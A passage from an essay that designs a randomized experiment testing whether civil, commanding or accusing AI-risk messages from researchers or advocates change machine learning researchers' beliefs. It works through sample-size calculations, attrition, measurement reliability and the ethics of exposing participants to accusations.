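A proper test would begin by asking several thousand machine learning researchers, at universities and companies, questions about AI risk. A few weeks later, the experimenters would randomly assign them to seven groups. Six groups would read the same evidence, each with a different combination of tone (civil, commanding or accusing) and source (a respected machine learning researcher or a professional advocate). The seventh, the no-message group, would read an unrelated article.

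The messengers should be real people who agree to sign the text, so that the experimenters don't have to deceive anyone. It may be hard to find a respected researcher who will sign the accusation.

The necessary size depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. For two groups of equal size, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of *d* standard deviations, the number of people in each group is about

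*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 16 / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 comes from the required chance of detection. Detecting an effect of 0.2 requires 16 / 0.04 = 400 people per group, and detecting an effect half that size requires four times as many, 16 / 0.01 = 1,600.

| Effect to detect | People per group | People in all seven groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43 (anger at forceful wording) | About 90 | About 600 |
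| 0.2 | 400 | 2,800 |
| 0.1 (a typical persuasive message) | 1,600 | 11,200 |

An experiment with 100 researchers per group would therefore probably detect anger at a command but miss a change in belief of ordinary size. Readers could easily conclude from it that forceful outreach makes people angry without changing their beliefs.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, in what they described as the largest survey of its kind. That is almost enough people for seven groups of 400. At Field's response rate of about 10%, recruiting 2,800 people would take 28,000 invitations. Detecting an effect of 0.1 with seven groups would take 112,000 invitations. There may be fewer suitable people than that who would open the email.

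The first round of questions reduces the number of people needed. If people's answers before and after reading correlate at *r*, adjusting for the earlier answers multiplies the required sample by 1 − *r*². With a correlation of .7, the number per group for an effect of 0.1 falls from 1,600 to about 820. An experiment with one messenger, three versions and a no-message group would then need about 3,300 people, not many more than Grace and colleagues reached. With only one messenger, it would not show whether the choice of messenger matters.

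Testing whether an accusation does more harm coming from an advocate than from a fellow researcher requires a large sample. The experimenters have to compare two differences, each with its own error, which doubles the number of people needed in each group. Detecting a gap of 0.2 standard deviations between the two messengers would take about 800 people per group.

Reliable questions also save people. Random error makes a real effect look smaller, by a factor equal to the square root of the measure's reliability. If the true effect is 0.2, a single question with a reliability of .50 would require

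16 / (0.2² × .50) = 800

people per group. A scale of four such questions, with a reliability of .80, would require 500. The scales should also be wide enough to avoid ceiling effects.

Everyone would first answer anonymously. The experimenters would then ask a random half to answer again under their own names, where colleagues could see. A gap between the two sets would help identify opponents who had become more vocal without becoming more opposed. Other questions would ask how angry participants felt and what they thought of the author. A practical choice, such as whether to attend a seminar on AI risk, would show whether any of this affected behavior.

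About six weeks later, everyone would answer the main questions again and then read a new, civil argument from someone else. If researchers who had read the accusation were less open to this argument than the no-message group, that would support Byrnes's fear that insulting people makes them harder for the next advocate to persuade. Some people will drop out by then. More than a quarter of McDiarmid's psychologists did not return, and at that rate the experimenters would need to start with about 530 people to keep 400. They should also check whether reading an accusation makes people more likely to drop out.

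The experiment would support the hardening claim if the command or the accusation left researchers privately less concerned than the no-message group, and the difference lasted six weeks. If only their opinion of the author fell, advocates would have hurt their reputation without hardening anyone's views on risk. If the civil version also reduced concern, the argument itself would be the most likely cause. If nothing changed, the experiment would rule out large backfires but not small ones, because the margin of error with 400 people per group would be about 0.14 standard deviations.

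With 400 people per group, 800 researchers would receive an accusation. If accusations do as much damage as some advocates fear, the experiment would cause some of that damage. The experimenters could test the accusation on a small number of people first and explain the study to everyone at the end. But the explanation would have to wait until after the follow-up, and a researcher who has been angry at a colleague for six weeks may resent learning that the accusation was part of a study.
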